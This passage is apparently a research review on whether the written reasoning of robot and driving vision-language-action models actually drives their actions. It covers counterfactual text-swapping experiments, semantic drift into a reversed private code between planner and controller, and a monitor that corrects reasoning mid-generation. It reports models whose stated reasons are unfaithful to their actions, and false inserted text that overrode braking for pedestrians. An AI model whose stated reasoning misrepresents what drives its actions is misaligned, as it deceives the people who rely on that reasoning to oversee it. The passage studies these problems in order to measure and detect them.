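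Training both layers together for reward is riskier. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, analyse a game in which a planner sees a triangle or a square and sends the message "push red" or "push blue". The controller sees only the message and pushes a button. Both earn a reward if the controller pushes red for a triangle or blue for a square, whatever the message was. Let $\theta_I$ be the probability that the planner sends the message that fits the shape, and $\theta_E$ the probability that the controller pushes the button named in the message. Training changes them at rates proportional to

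$$\frac{d\theta_I}{dt} \propto \theta_E - \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \frac{d\theta_E}{dt} \propto \theta_I - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Each layer adapts to the other's current behavior. Suppose the controller starts out pushing the named button 70% of the time, but the planner sends the fitting message only 20% of the time. At first, the planner sends the fitting message more often, because the controller usually pushes the named button. Meanwhile, the controller pushes the named button less often, and changes faster than the planner, because the planner usually sends the wrong message. By the time the controller's $\theta_E$ has fallen to 0.5, the planner's $\theta_I$ has risen only to about 0.28, and both then fall to 0. The planner ends up sending "push blue" for every triangle, and the controller responds by pushing red. They earn the reward every time, but anyone who relied on the messages would always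 be wrong. Jacob and colleagues prove that the meanings reverse whenever the two probabilities initially add up to less than 1.

They also prove that a second task can prevent the reversal. One controller serves two planners, whose tasks require opposite buttons for the same shape. If the planners start with the same habits, their misuses of words push the controller in opposite directions and cancel out. Meanwhile, both planners adapt to the controller, which keeps the ordinary meanings if it initially favours them. The proof covers only agents with one adjustable number each, but sharing a controller among tasks also reduced drift in a strategy game where neural networks played both roles and the planner chose from 500 commands.

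Another option is to train the layers separately on the same human-labelled instructions, as with the basic agent in *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026). Its controller is trained on the correct instructions and gets the planner's versions only when the agent is run. The layers have no shared reward that could change what the words mean, but the controller isn't trained to handle the planner's mistakes. It also receives the overall task, so it could act without relying on the subgoal.

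A private code becomes a risk when success at the task can change how the controller responds to a command. Descriptions of training can be misleading about whether this happens. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) calls the training of its two layers joint, and the layers do share much of one network. But each layer learns from its own dataset, with subgoals written as text, and success at the task does not change how the controller responds.

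### Finding the faulty layer by correcting the subgoals

When a layered agent fails, a tester can replace the planner's subgoals with correct ones and leave the controller unchanged. If the agent succeeds, the planner's subgoals were at fault. If it still fails, the fault is in the controller or in how it receives subgoals. The person who chose commands for Chen and colleagues' robot in effect ran this test.

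The test works even if nobody can read the subgoals. *Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) adds a planner whose subgoals are vectors representing future camera images. The lower layer is LeWorldModel, which predicts how actions will change a scene and searches for actions that lead to a goal, rather than using a network to output movements directly. In one task, the agent had to push a T-shaped block into a target position that was 50 time steps away in a recorded demonstration.

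The system succeeded in 52.7% of attempts without the added planner and in only 38.7% with it. To find out why, Caselli and colleagues kept the lower layer the same but replaced the planner's subgoals with vectors computed from later images in the demonstration. Success rose to 73.3%. Correct subgoals thus cut the failure rate by about 35 percentage points, from 61.3% to 26.7%, so most of the failures were due to the planner's subgoals.

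The planner searched for a sequence of two subgoals whose predicted end was close to the goal. A further measurement showed that the predicted end was very close, but the first subgoal was often a poor target for the lower layer. Keeping the search close to behaviour from the training recordings, and following the resulting subgoals in order without replanning, raised success to 64.0%. Caselli and colleagues found this fault without interpreting the vectors. They trained a decoder to turn the vectors into pictures, but used it only for illustration.

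In the reverse test, Hu and colleagues replaced the controller with a script that carried out almost any suitable command correctly and did nothing if it could not interpret the command. With their full planning system, the robot completed about 95% of a set of difficult long tasks. Removing parts of that system, such as the text description of the scene or the memory, could reduce the success rate to nearly zero. So even with an almost perfect controller, the robot depended on the planner for usable commands.

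Neither test always shows whether the planner or the controller is at fault, because a correct subgoal may still be a bad choice for a particular controller. Park and colleagues had a robot insert several plugs into a power strip, where some orders of insertion were much more likely to succeed than others. With the controller fixed, the success rate in unfamiliar arrangements was 24.4% with a simple planner and 42.2% with one that compared several sequences and had learned from failed attempts. A plug that misses its socket looks like an execution failure, but a different order would sometimes have prevented the miss. These misses all count towards the execution gap if a subgoal only has to fit the task, but some are planning errors if it also has to suit the controller.

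### How often both parts of the account hold

An explanation such as "the robot picked up the soup because the soup belongs in the basket" is true only if the planner chose the subgoal for that reason and the controller carried it out. Suppose testers find that the stated reason is true in 80% of cases and that the controller carries out the subgoal in 70%. These figures do not determine how often both conditions hold.

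In 100 cases, the reason is false in 20 and the controller fails in 30. If these are all different cases, 50 have at least one fault and both parts hold in the other 50. If the 20 cases with a false reason are all among the 30 failures, both parts hold in 70. The general rule for two events $A$ and $B$ is

$$\max\big(0,\; P(A)+P(B)-1\big) \;\le\; P(A \text{ and } B) \;\le\; \min\big(P(A),\,P(B)\big),$$

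which gives a range of 50% to 70%. If the two kinds of fault were independent, the figure would be 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%, but there is little reason to expect independence. A cluttered counter might confuse both layers at once and move the figure towards 70%. On the other hand, a planner may write true reasons mostly for unusual tasks, where it needs written reasoning, and these may be the tasks that the controller handles worst. On routine tasks, the controller would do well while the planner added reasons it had not used. That would move the figure towards 50%. To find the actual figure, testers have to check the reason and the outcome in the same runs.

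## Why agreement between words and actions does not prove influence

Suppose a car is approaching a red light. Its driving model writes "stop for the red light", and the car stops. The text may have caused the braking, or the image of the light may have produced the text and the braking by separate routes through the network. In the second case, the light is a common cause of both, and the model can pass the consistency check in Proposition 1 without being faithful.

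Most of the evidence on this problem comes from single models that write text and then drive.

### Telling a common cause from a chain

*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how to distinguish a causal chain from a common cause in language models. In a causal chain, the instruction produces the reasoning, which produces the answer. With a common cause, the instruction produces both the reasoning and the answer. A tester can distinguish them by changing either the instruction or the reasoning while keeping the other fixed. Only changes to the reasoning affect the answer in a chain, while only changes to the instruction affect it with a common cause.

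In tests, GPT-3.5, an older language model, showed a common cause on one task, where the instruction produced both the reasoning and the answer, and a chain on another, where the reasoning affected the answer. When the model added long numbers, putting wrong digits into its reasoning lowered its accuracy only from 78.2% to 76.4%. A misleading hint in the instruction lowered it to 22.8%, even though the reasoning stayed the same. On school mathematics problems, wrong digits in the reasoning lowered accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%, while the hint made almost no difference.

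The common cause can also be inside the model. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) describes common-cause reasoning as an explanation after the fact, based on a belief the model already holds. A driving model that fails to detect a pedestrian may both omit the pedestrian from its text and fail to brake. Comparing many runs of the same scene doesn't solve the problem, because the model may detect the pedestrian in some runs and not in others.

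Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, tested Alpamayo R1, a driving model from NVIDIA, by adding noise, fog or extreme lighting to the camera images from 1,996 recorded drives. When the model's explanation changed, even by one word, its planned path shifted 5.3 times as much as when the explanation stayed the same. A changed explanation may therefore be a useful warning sign. They describe errors as passing from the image through the reasoning to the path, but they altered the images and not the text, so poor images could have changed the explanation and the path separately.

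Words and actions can agree when they depend on different things. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving models that received camera images and a written record of the car's recent motion. They mirrored the sideways part of that record, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned manoeuvre reversed, while the written reasoning still correctly supported the original one. This happened in every sample they inspected from their main model. The planned path evidently depended on the motion record, and the text on the images. On an ordinary drive the path and the text would mostly agree, because a car about to turn left has often already started to move left.

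### A test of agreement and influence in the same models

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured both agreement and influence in three driving models. Before it plans a path, ORION writes answers to three questions: what the scene looks like, which objects matter and what the car should do. Alpamayo R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 each write a single sentence, and the part of the model that produces the path receives the activations from that sentence along with image features.

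The models drove in CARLA, a driving simulator, in clear weather with no other traffic. Each scenario contained exactly one thing that might require a reaction: a pedestrian, a stopped car, a traffic light or a stop sign. The details varied. For instance, a pedestrian might stand in the lane or cross early enough to be out of the way, and a stopped car might be in the model's lane or the next one.

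Nguyen and colleagues scored agreement by having three language models read each text and vote on whether it called for speeding up, holding speed or slowing down. They then compared the result with the speed that the driving model commanded next. The comparison was lenient, because either meaning counted when the text or the command could reasonably mean two things, and a change in speed of less than 10% could pass as holding speed. They averaged the score over each metre of road so that a long wait at a light didn't dominate it.

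ORION scored between 74% and 100% at every distance in every type of scenario. The Alpamayo models often scored much lower as they got closer. Alpamayo R1 fell to 40% near crossing pedestrians, and Alpamayo 1.5 fell to 13% when it was 10 to 20 metres from a car blocking its lane. Both Alpamayo models scored at least 99% for pedestrians in the lane, where ORION fell to about 80%. With all reported figures weighted equally, ORION averaged 89%, Alpamayo R1 78% and Alpamayo 1.5 77%.

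ORION's text was often wrong about the scene. When it mentioned a nearby traffic light that was red, it gave the wrong colour nearly half the time. Nguyen and colleagues inspected 126 outputs by hand and found that ORION's three answers contradicted one another in 14.3% of them.

To measure influence, researchers replaced each model's text with other text and kept all other inputs the same. As a control, they first removed the model's own text and reinserted it by the same procedure. The planned paths of the Alpamayo models did not change, and ORION's changed by less than two millimetres, probably because of rounding in the hardware. Any larger change must therefore come from the new words and not from the replacement procedure.

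The table shows the average change in each model's planned travel distance on empty roads. A minus sign means a shorter planned distance.

| Inserted text | ORION, 3 seconds ahead | Alpamayo R1, 2 seconds ahead | Alpamayo 1.5, 2 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own text | 0.00 m | 0.00 m | 0.00 m |
| Pedestrian in the lane, so stop | +0.19 m | −0.04 m | −0.35 m |
| Stationary car in the lane, so stop | not tested | −0.07 m | −0.39 m |
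| Red light, so stop | +0.22 m | not tested | not tested |
| Road clear, so accelerate | +0.17 m | +0.05 m | +0.08 m |

### ORION: high agreement without influence from meaning

ORION planned to go further whether the inserted text called for stopping or accelerating. When Nguyen and colleagues kept a "stop" text in place for a whole drive, the car's average speed rose from 6.45 to more than 8 metres per second.

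Nguyen and colleagues found a text that slowed ORION down. The model had written it while the car was braking, but the text recommended staying in the lane and maintaining speed. When they inserted it at every step of another drive, the planned path became 0.437 metres shorter on average. They then shuffled the words randomly, which destroyed the meaning, and the path was still 0.429 metres shorter. Nine repetitions of this comparison gave nearly the same result.

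The word "depicts" appeared in all of ORION's scene descriptions on that road. Replacing the entire text with this one word, repeated to the same length, made the path 0.846 metres shorter, almost twice the original effect. Three repetitions made the path slightly longer, and 150 made it 3.7 metres shorter.

ORION's text therefore affects its driving, but not through what the words mean. A tester who checked only whether new text changed the path would have found a clear effect and might have concluded that the model follows its reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the text and the path agree so often because each responds independently to the same images.

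### Alpamayo 1.5: lower agreement with real influence

With Alpamayo 1.5, the path changed in the direction the words implied. Each change was small, but they added up as the car drove along the altered paths. With "stop for the stationary car" inserted at every step, the car was 20.1 metres behind its usual position after 5.9 seconds, a gap of about a third of the route's length. With the pedestrian text, it was 14.9 metres behind. The "accelerate" text made no clear difference on that drive.

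The "accelerate" text did make a difference on a second empty road, in a suburb. Alpamayo 1.5 kept getting stuck there while describing nonexistent speed bumps and animals, and it did not finish any of its four attempts. With the "accelerate" text in place, it finished all four. The model's false descriptions had apparently been causing the car to get stuck.

The low agreement score seems to be largely due to timing. Alpamayo 1.5 starts to brake early and is already moving slowly well before it reaches the obstacle. Its text still calls for slowing down, but the car is now holding its low speed, which counts as a mismatch. Between 2 and 4 metres per second, the model held its speed in 920 of the 921 cases where its text called for slowing, and in all 1,204 cases where it called for accelerating. Whether such a case counted as agreement depended on tiny changes in the commanded speed. The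 text may have had little influence at these speeds, but the score cannot show how much influence it had earlier, when the car began to brake.

Alpamayo R1 has the same design as the newer Alpamayo 1.5, but the two "stop" texts had only between an eighth and a fifth as much effect on it. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, which trained Alpamayo 1.5 to keep its text and driving consistent. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a reward of this kind, which combines the quality of the reasoning, its consistency with the action and the quality of the path. However, Alpamayo 1.5 also had a stronger base model and more training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

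### When the images override the text

Nguyen and colleagues also placed obstacles in front of Alpamayo 1.5 while still inserting the false text that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. The model always stopped when it used its own text.

| Obstacle | Runs in which the false text overrode braking |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | 4 of 4 |
| Pedestrian in the centre | 3 of 4 |
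| Stopped car filling the lane | 0 of 4 |

They interpret this as a threshold effect, in which text can override the images when an obstacle is inconspicuous but not when it dominates the view. Four runs per obstacle are too few to show that the pedestrian's position matters. The contrast between the pedestrians and the car is clearer, but visibility may not fully explain it, since the model may also have learned to treat cars and people differently.

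The same model's text can determine the action in one scene and be redundant in another. Suppose Alpamayo 1.5 writes "stop for the stationary car" and stops. The text describes the scene correctly and agrees with the action, but the model would have stopped even if it had written the opposite. If the obstacle is instead a pedestrian near the kerb, replacing a correct sentence with a false one can cause a collision. Making the text more influential therefore also makes its errors more dangerous.

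### Whether the result holds on real roads

ORION was trained on data from the CARLA simulator, but the Alpamayo models were trained on data from real roads. If Alpamayo 1.5 interprets simulated images poorly, its text may have more influence in the simulator than it would on a real street. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the effect sizes they measured as upper limits, though they expect the directions of the effects to hold.

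In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested the same three models on recordings of real drives. Alpamayo's recordings were in the format it was built for. They compared texts with a changed meaning to paraphrases of the original, to rule out effects of wording alone. In Alpamayo 1.5, changing the meaning moved the path 14% to 19% as much as blanking out the cameras did. On the same scale, the effect in Alpamayo R1 was about 15% for one kind of rewrite and about 3% or less for the other two.

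Replacing ORION's text with meaningless filler changed its path, but rewriting its decision as the opposite had no more effect than a paraphrase. These results support the contrast between ORION and Alpamayo 1.5, but they also suggest that the images matter far more than the text, even for Alpamayo 1.5, which does respond to the text's meaning.

Manalu and colleagues also found high agreement and weak influence in a fourth model, AutoVLA. When its written decision was to move left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. Yet inserting a decision from a different scene moved the path by only 0.012 metres more than a paraphrase did, while deleting the text moved it by 0.450 metres more. Rewriting the decision as its opposite had an intermediate effect of 0.196 metres.

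For Alpamayo 1.5, the stated side matched the path in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. This measure may be too strict for small manoeuvres because it uses the side where the path ends. If a car moved slightly left within its lane, as stated, on a road that bends right, it would count as a mismatch.

The measured agreement between words and actions also depends on how many actions the tester compares. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) compared four steering and speed actions in each unusual road situation they tested, such as an accident or a road closure. All four matched in only 16% of cases for Alpamayo 1.5 and 14% for its successor, Alpamayo 2.

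Wagner and colleagues then hid the reasoning from the part of each model that produces the path. Planning quality, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose slightly, from 4.69 to 4.81 for Alpamayo 1.5 and from 5.06 to 5.10 for Alpamayo 2. They infer that information probably bypasses the text. That is plausible, but a planning score doesn't directly measure influence. Two different paths can be equally good, so the text could change where the car goes without changing the score. To measure influence, a tester has to compare the paths themselves. The same caution applies to another test by Song and colleagues, in which a contradictory decision barely changed the planning score, from 92.6 to 92.4 out of 100.

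### Knowing which object caused a manoeuvre

The sentence "I slowed down for the pedestrian" can also be wrong about the scene. The pedestrian may have been visible but irrelevant, and the car may have slowed for a traffic light. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell which objects mattered.

They sorted the objects in recorded street scenes into three groups. An active object is one whose absence would have changed what the car did:

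$$\text{active}(X) \iff S(G) \neq S(G^{-X})$$

Here $S$ is the car's speed, acceleration and change of direction, $G$ is the actual scene, and $G^{-X}$ is the same scene with object $X$ missing for the previous two seconds. A dormant object has no effect now but could have one after a single realistic change within half a second. A distractor is visible but neither active nor dormant. For example, when a car drives through a green light, the light is active, a pedestrian waiting at the crossing is dormant, and a car parked at the roadside is a distractor.

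Nobody can rerun a recorded drive with an object missing, so these labels are judgments. A language model proposed them and people checked them, correcting 46% of the scenes. The final set contains 7,285 questions, such as whether removing a certain object would have changed the car's behaviour.

The best of 13 models, the general-purpose Cosmos-Reason2, answered 70.6% of questions correctly, while guessing would give 45.8%. ORION scored 57.3% and Alpamayo 1.5 scored 36.9%. Answers in an unreadable format counted as wrong, which lowered some scores and is probably why ORION got no multiple-choice questions right.

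Even a perfect score would not show that a model's rationales are faithful, because the questions concern a car that a person was driving. A correct answer shows that the model understands that driver's situation, but not what determines the model's own path. Chembu and colleagues therefore also described a change to the scene, such as a light turning red, and asked for a new path. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of these cases. Across the 13 models, correct answers and accurate paths on the original scenes were almost uncorrelated, though 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

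One of their experiments conflicts with the results for Alpamayo 1.5. In a scene where the car was accelerating through a green light, they replaced the model's reasoning with five alternatives, including an emergency stop and turns to either side. The path did not change, even when they also hid the camera images and the record of the car's motion. With so little other information available, the text should have had some effect if the model could use it, so the inserted text may never have reached the part that produces the path. The experiment also covered only one scene. Nguyen and colleagues found effects over hundreds of driving steps, and Manalu and colleagues found them in a set of 349 real driving events, so those results deserve more weight.

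## What happens to the action when the stated reason is changed

When a tester replaces an agent's stated reason and keeps everything else the same, the action may stay the same, change in an unrelated way, or change as the new reason implies. For example, if the tester changes "soup" to "butter" in a robot's text, the arm may still go to the soup, merely slow down, or go to the butter. Only a move to the butter supports reading the text as the reason for the movement.

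The driving model ORION slowed down when its text consisted of one repeated word, an effect unrelated to meaning. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), an agent's choice shifted toward the action supported by the reasoning it was given. The experimenters combined the prompt for one decision with part of the reasoning from another, which had led to a different action. Whether they inserted the first 10%, 50% or 90% of that reasoning, the agent gave the action it had led to an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with only 0.13 to 0.17 for the action that matched the prompt.

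Most robot experiments record only whether the task succeeded, which by itself does not show whether the arm followed the changed reason. To find out, a tester has to record where the arm went or design the experiment so that only the stated reason could have led it to the right goal.

### Swapping object names in DeepThinkVLA

Two groups have changed the reasoning of the same robot model, DeepThinkVLA, and reached results that seem to conflict. DeepThinkVLA is a single model that receives camera images and an instruction, writes a short text about the scene and the next step, outputs ten small movements, and then writes a new text. Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025, *DeepThinkVLA*) first trained the model on recordings with added reasoning texts, most of them written by other AI models. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewarded success at the task and a correctly formatted text,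 but not the content of the reasoning.

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (March 2026, since revised), Trinh, Azam and colleagues changed the object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both. They replaced each name with another from a fixed list, so "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". Their main experiment used LIBERO-Goal, a suite of ten tasks set in the same simulated scene. They ran each of four conditions 600 times.

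| Condition | Instruction | Reasoning text | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Reasoning corrupted | Correct | The model's own, with names swapped | 76.5% |
| Both corrupted | Names swapped | Written from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Reasoning restored | Names swapped | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

For the last condition, the experimenters ran the model twice at each step. In the first run, it received the current images and the correct instruction, and they kept its reasoning text but discarded its movements. In the second, it received the same images, the swapped instruction and the reasoning text from the first run, and the arm carried out the resulting movements. The correct instruction could therefore affect the arm's movements only through the reasoning text.

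Restoring the reasoning raised success by 47.8 percentage points, with gains on all ten tasks. This is good evidence that the text steered the arm toward a particular goal. The scene allowed ten different goals, and the arm more often reached the one the text named, which a disturbance alone would be unlikely to cause.

The size of the effect is less certain. Restoring the text both removes a wrong text and supplies a correct one, and Trinh and colleagues did not test the swapped instruction without any text. Without a misleading text, the robot might sometimes have guessed the task from the instruction's verb, since only one of the ten tasks involves turning something on. The procedure for inserting text also duplicated the markers around it. At the one moment the team checked, reinserting the model's own text changed the first movement by at most 0.024, while the largest position component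 of that movement was 0.092. They did not measure whether the duplication affected success.

Before running the restored condition, the researchers predicted that success would be 5 to 15 points below the clean runs. It was 38.0 points below, so they rejected their hypothesis that the reasoning text determines the target almost alone. The shortfall may arise because the instruction itself influences the arm, or because receiving two contradictory texts lowers success in general. The shortfall also varied greatly between tasks. Restoring the reasoning raised success at turning on the stove from 3.3% to 90.0%, but raised success at putting the wine bottle on the rack only from 0% to 10.0%.

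Corrupting the reasoning alone lowered the score by 20.8 points. This figure doesn't show whether the robot followed the corrupted text, because the experimenters scored only the correct goal. They also watched five runs of the stove task. In three, the swapped text named a basket, a moka pot or milk, none of which was in the scene, and the robot turned on the stove anyway. In the other two, the text named the cream cheese, which was there, and the robot acted on it and failed the task. One of those texts ended "Turn the knob on the cream cheese". Five runs can only suggest a pattern, but if the robot follows the text only when the named object is present, the 20.8-point drop understates the text's influence, because most names on the list of replacements refer to objects missing from the scene.

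Trinh and colleagues also mention that Zawalski and colleagues used human feedback to rewrite an earlier robot model's reasoning once per run. The model's success rate on its hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%. The instruction was correct throughout, so this experiment is closer to how an operator would correct a robot by editing its reasoning.

### Correctability and actionability

*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions about correcting a robot's reasoning. *Correctability* is whether a monitor can detect unreliable reasoning and improve it while the model is still writing. *Actionability* is whether correcting the reasoning that bears on an action changes behaviour in the intended direction. A model can have only the first property, so that corrections make its text more accurate without improving its movements.

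To correct the reasoning, they trained a second model to predict from the images and the text so far whether the finished text would be correct. When the prediction falls below a threshold, the system adjusts the probabilities of the ten likeliest next words or word fragments:

$$\pi'(w \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi(w \mid s)\,\exp\{\beta\,(g(s, w) - \bar g)\}$$

Here $\pi(w \mid s)$ is the original probability of word $w$ after the images and text $s$, and $g(s,w)$ is the second model's score for the text if it continues with $w$. The average score of the ten candidates is $\bar g$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. For DeepThinkVLA, $\beta$ was 10, so a word that scored 0.1 above the average became about 2.7 times as likely relative to one with the average score. The robot model stayed unchanged.

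Correcting DeepThinkVLA's reasoning made it more accurate but did not significantly change how often the robot succeeded. An AI judge rated 69.3% of claims about whether the gripper held an object as correct before the correction and 90.2% after it. For claims about what to do next, the figures were 68.8% and 85.9%. Over 1,509 runs on LIBERO-Plus, the set of tasks with altered conditions, the success rate went from 78.9% to 78.3%. The correction turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures, so the text did affect the outcome of some runs.

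#### Stated intentions and finger movements

Karnik and colleagues also compared the text with how the robot's fingers moved. About 81% of the texts stated an intention to grasp or release something. Over the next ten movements, the fingers moved more than 2 millimetres in the stated direction in 9.0% of these cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and stayed within 2 millimetres in 76.1%. Correcting the text raised the share that moved in the stated direction to 14.0% and lowered the share that moved the opposite way to 10.4%.

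The 9.0% figure probably understates how faithful the text is. Ten movements cover only a small part of a task, so a text such as "grasp the soup" may be a true plan while the arm is still on its way or when the fingers are already closed around the can. Opposite movements are harder to explain this way, especially since they followed 23.7% of intentions to release. Some of them could still fit a text that mentions picking up an object and releasing it elsewhere, because the fingers would have to close first.

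#### Replacing the whole text

The most direct test replaced the reasoning in the same 100 runs. Some replacements reversed one kind of claim and left the rest of the text unchanged, for example by changing "is now holding" to "is now not holding".

| Text given to the model | Task success | Gripper commands that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning | 86% | 0% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% | 19.1% |
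| Claims about holding reversed | 87% | 26.7% |
| Object names altered | 87% | 25.8% |
| Positions altered | 88% | 24.2% |
| Actions reversed, such as "grasp" to "release" | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| No reasoning | 91% | 18.6% |

None of the differences in success is statistically significant, although an effect of a few points could easily go undetected in 100 runs. The changed gripper commands show that the text has some influence, but in these runs the influence did not follow what the text said. Reversing "grasp" and "release" is the edit most relevant to the gripper, yet it changed fewer commands than gibberish did. None of the replacements detectably changed how closely the hand approached the target, and the largest average difference was 1.3 millimetres.

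### Corrected reasoning in a driving model

Karnik and colleagues applied the same correction to Alpamayo 1.5, the driving model whose planned path had followed inserted text except when a stopped car filled its lane. The share of correct reasoning texts rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. In one scene, the model was about to drive on because the light for straight traffic was green, although the left-turn arrow that applied to it was yellow. After the researchers inserted text about the arrow, the model planned to slow to a stop. The planned path's average distance from the car's recorded path fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres.

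They then had the model drive in simulated versions of 888 recorded scenes. They classed 300 of these as hard because the uncorrected model had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded path. On the hard scenes, correcting the reasoning cut collisions from 46 (15.33%) to 32 (10.67%). On the full set, the rate fell from 16.22% to 15.32%, which is not a significant change. By subtraction, collisions in the other 588 scenes rose slightly, from 98 to 104, so the benefit was confined to the hard scenes.

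The hard scenes were ones where the first attempt had gone wrong, so a second attempt might have gone better by chance. A comparison method makes chance a less likely explanation for the collision results. The model wrote four complete texts, and the method used the one that the second model rated highest. This raised the share of correct texts to 85.9%, but the collision rate on the hard scenes stayed at 15.33%. The result also shows that more accurate reasoning does not always make even Alpamayo 1.5 safer.

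The car's speed gives some evidence that its actions change in the direction the statements imply. On the hard scenes, the correction increased the number of statements about braking from 2,701 to 6,066. The total reduction in speed after these statements grew from 8.4 to 24.0 metres per second, a somewhat larger proportional increase. Extra braking might prevent collisions even if the stated reasons were wrong, so it would help to compare these drives with others in which the same number of braking statements appeared at random moments.

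### How both DeepThinkVLA results can hold

Neither group ran the other's experiment, so any account of how their results fit together is an inference. The most important difference is probably whether the goal can be identified from the scene alone. In LIBERO-Goal it cannot, because all ten tasks start from the same scene. In the other three LIBERO suites, the scene often makes the goal clear enough that words add little information.

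*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained another robot model on all four suites without instructions to measure how much of the task can be inferred from the scene alone. The table compares that model's success with the drop in DeepThinkVLA's success when object names in its reasoning are swapped.

| Suite | What the words must supply | Success without instructions | Points lost when names in the reasoning are swapped |
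|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The goal itself | 9.8% | 19.3 |
| Spatial | Which of two identical bowls to move | 90.2% | 6.2 |
| Long | Little, since most scenes have only one task | 86.0% | 4.7 |
| Object | Which object to put in the basket | 99.6% | 3.2 |

(The last column comes from an earlier set of runs by Trinh and colleagues. After they rebuilt their software, the loss on the Goal suite was the 20.8 points given above.)

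Other models vary widely in how much they depend on the scene. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran three trained models without instructions. On the Object suite, one still succeeded in 98.2% of runs and another in only 26.8%. On the Goal suite, all three fell to about 10% or less. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) also reports that a model's architecture strongly affects how much it relies on such visual shortcuts. The figures for the other three suites may therefore not carry over to DeepThinkVLA, but no model could identify a LIBERO-Goal task from the scene alone.

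As in Luo's tests, a familiar scene can also override the words. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup and told the robot to pick up the salad dressing. The robot grasped the soup. In a scene like that, changing a sentence in the reasoning would probably make little difference to the action.

The mix of suites may not be the whole explanation. The losses in the last column average about 8 points. If Karnik and colleagues spread their 100 runs evenly over the four suites, altering the object names should have lowered success by roughly that much. Instead, success rose by 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 7. Their edits may have been weaker, since they changed the text only when it contained a claim of the relevant kind. Trinh and colleagues replaced every object name on their list at every step, and found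 this more damaging than reversing direction words, shuffling sentences or inserting random words.

The two groups also tested different claims. The automatic correction mostly improved statements about grasping and the next action. It had little room to improve the naming of objects, which was already correct 94.4% of the time. DeepThinkVLA's text may help determine which object the arm goes to, while the images determine when the fingers close, which would make its reasoning actionable for the choice of object but not for the grasp. Running each of the eight texts from the replacement test several hundred times on the Goal suite would check this.

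### When several causes favour the same action

Yin and colleagues had also tested their model's reasoning, with a result that looks odd at first. When they replaced the text with meaningless placeholders, success on LIBERO-Goal was 96.0%, almost the same as with normal reasoning. When they replaced it with random content, success fell to 60.2%. The first result suggests that the text does nothing, and the second that it matters a great deal. (The harm from meaningless text varies between studies, and gibberish did none in the runs of Karnik and colleagues. The kind of nonsense may matter.)

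Their explanation is that the model uses a coherent text if there is one and otherwise falls back on what it has learned to do in a given scene. On the Goal suite, however, the scene doesn't identify the task, so the model must also fall back on the instruction, which normally names the same goal as the reasoning. Either the instruction or the reasoning is enough on its own, so removing one changes almost nothing.

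Philosophers call this overdetermination. Under a simple test of causation, something is a cause only if the effect would not have occurred without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) notes that decades of discussion have cast doubt on any analysis that simple. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) gives the example of a forest that burns down after lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, when either would have been enough. Removing either one alone would not have prevented the fire, so the simple test would count neither as a cause.

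Halpern and Pearl's definition of causality avoids this problem by letting the tester hold the other cause fixed. With the lightning held absent, the fire depends on the match, so the match counts as a cause. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) points out that the problem doesn't arise when the fire needs both the match and the lightning, because removing either one then prevents the fire.

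The soup robot can be in the same situation. Let $S$, $I$ and $R$ be 1 if the familiar scene, the instruction and the rationale, respectively, favour the soup, and suppose that any one of them is enough:

$$\text{arm goes to the soup} \iff S \lor I \lor R$$

On an ordinary run, $R$, $S$ and $I$ are all 1. If a tester deletes the rationale, $R$ becomes 0 and the arm still goes to the soup. Deleting it changes the action only if $S$ and $I$ are also 0. An unchanged action therefore does not show that the model ignores the rationale. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* defines reasoning as necessary if changing it changes the answer, and an overdetermined reason can fail that test even though the model uses it.

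Overdetermination also occurs among the sentences of a single text. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of language models. For Kimi-K2.5, this changed the answer to only 1.4% of school mathematics problems. Yet the model needed the reasoning as a whole, since it solved 96% of these problems when it could write out its reasoning and 2% when it had to answer directly.

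Removing a sentence had more effect when the evidence was mixed. It changed Claude Opus's answer in 3% of cases for film reviews with a single cue, and in 35% for reviews with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. An experimenter who uses only one-sided cases will therefore tend to find that reasoning has little effect on the answer.

### Tests that tell an idle reason from a redundant one

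Suppose soup and butter are both on the counter and the robot has fetched each equally often, so the scene favours neither. The table shows what three robots would do. The first ignores its text. The second follows its text and uses the instruction only if there is no text. The third follows the instruction and uses its text only if the instruction is unclear.

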